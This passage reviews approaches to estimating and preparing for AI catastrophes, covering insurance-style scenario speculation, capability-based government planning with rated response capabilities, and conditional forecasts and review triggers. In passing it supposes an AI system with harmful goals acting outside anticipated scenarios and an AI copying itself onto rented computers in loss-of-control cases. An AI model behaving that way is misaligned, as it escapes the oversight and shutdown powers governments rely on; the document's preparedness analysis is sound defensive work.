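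The level of detail also makes the total risk hard to estimate, because the chance of exactly this bomb on exactly this Atlanta street corner is close to zero. The underwriters would have to judge the probability of a whole class of similar attacks and avoid counting the same attack under two stories.

Carpenter and colleagues derive the claimed benefits mathematically and report no trial of the process. In their model, an analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk, so her estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If she notices a quarter of the hospital risk, she misses £150 million of the £200 million. But this result assumes the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimated the risk fivefold, they would put it at £1 billion a year, and their error of £800 million would be much larger than hers.

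Proponents of dark speculation say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it. The Atlanta exercise can't settle this because it has insurers estimate their losses from the attack but not its probability. For AI catastrophes, the probability is likely to be harder to estimate than the losses.

They also acknowledge that their model treats attacks as independent, whereas real attacks may come in clusters, for example after hackers discover a new weakness. Publishing the stories could help attackers, and an AI system with harmful goals could choose an action that no story had covered. The authors therefore suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

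### Preparing before agreeing on likelihoods

Defence planners have long used capability-based planning, which means identifying what a government must be able to do across many possible crises. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to AI, arguing that it is easier to work out who would have to act in a crisis than to estimate how likely the crisis is. For example, officials could establish today which agency would detect an AI system copying itself onto rented computers, and who has the power to shut those computers down.

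The team collected scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, it looked for scenarios covering each combination of three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. It sought variety to avoid the bias of an earlier American set, in which 12 of the 15 planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

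The team then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about a capability: whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

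A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective without severe side effects. Under a "decisive" rule, it counts only those in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

In a pilot that rated 13 capabilities, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked highest under most of the rules. But mobilising institutions met the decisive rule in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. Raters thought that all but one of the capabilities would usually need preparation, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of the 13.

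Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two raters each. They suggest that if most rules keep producing the same order, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules count a capability once it is moderately effective, and this shared threshold accounts for some of their agreement. The decisive rule, the only one that requires the top effectiveness rating, produced the different order.

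They object that the method behind Britain's National Risk Register excludes the AI crises that are hardest to foresee. They say the underlying assessment omits emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, and officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years. The likelihood floor is also so low that it would not exclude an AI crisis with even a 0.01% chance of happening each year. The more serious problem is that officials must estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented crisis before they can compare it with the floor.

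The British government already has another way to prepare for emergencies. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment tested 23 kinds of emergency response, whatever the cause. Mengesha and colleagues want officials to add AI scenarios to that work, name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and check their working relationships with AI companies and allies before a crisis happens. These steps need few resources, and RAND's games about AI unrest also led to a recommendation to name a lead in advance.

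Likelihood is harder to ignore when preparations are expensive. Suppose one capability helps in 14 of 28 scenarios and another in seven. Counting scenarios favours the first, but the second may be the better purchase if its seven scenarios account for most of the probability. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting, and that their method can rank capabilities but not set budgets. Their four classes leave out mass unemployment and riots, so a planner worried about AI-driven social breakdown would have to add both.

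### Conditional questions and triggers

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately don't specify when a government should start paying for a capability. Sarma and colleagues address that decision in their RAND review. They recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected without waiting for agreement on a probability, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. They also argue that forecasts have been underused, partly because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a policy would change that chance.

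They therefore recommend conditional questions, which ask how likely an outcome is under each of several policies. Suppose forecasters put the chance of serious riots at 15% if unemployment benefits stay the same and at 8% if they rise. If riots would cost £30 billion, raising benefits would reduce the expected cost of riots by 0.07 × £30 billion = £2.1 billion, which a minister can compare with the cost of higher benefits.

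Ministers are more likely to raise benefits when they already fear riots, so the question needs careful wording. A forecaster who learns that benefits have risen might reasonably conclude that trouble is coming and give riots a 20% chance, which would make the policy look harmful. To avoid this, the organisers could ask her to assume that the government raised benefits for unrelated reasons. They could still score only one of her two forecasts, since the government will either raise benefits or not.

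Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which developments should trigger a review of their plans. Their examples include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These are more concrete than "rapid progress", but the second would fail the clairvoyance test without a definition of "substantially" and a way to measure the share. For jobs, they suggest responding to observed effects such as displaced workers. That is sensible for retraining schemes, which can expand as people lose work, but too late for anything that takes years to build.

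The response to a trigger should also be proportionate to the evidence. In the British example, unemployment above 7% raised the probability of Disorder from 10% to 25%, so Disorder would still not follow three times out of four. A trigger like this would justify reviewing the plans and making some inexpensive preparations, but not emergency powers.
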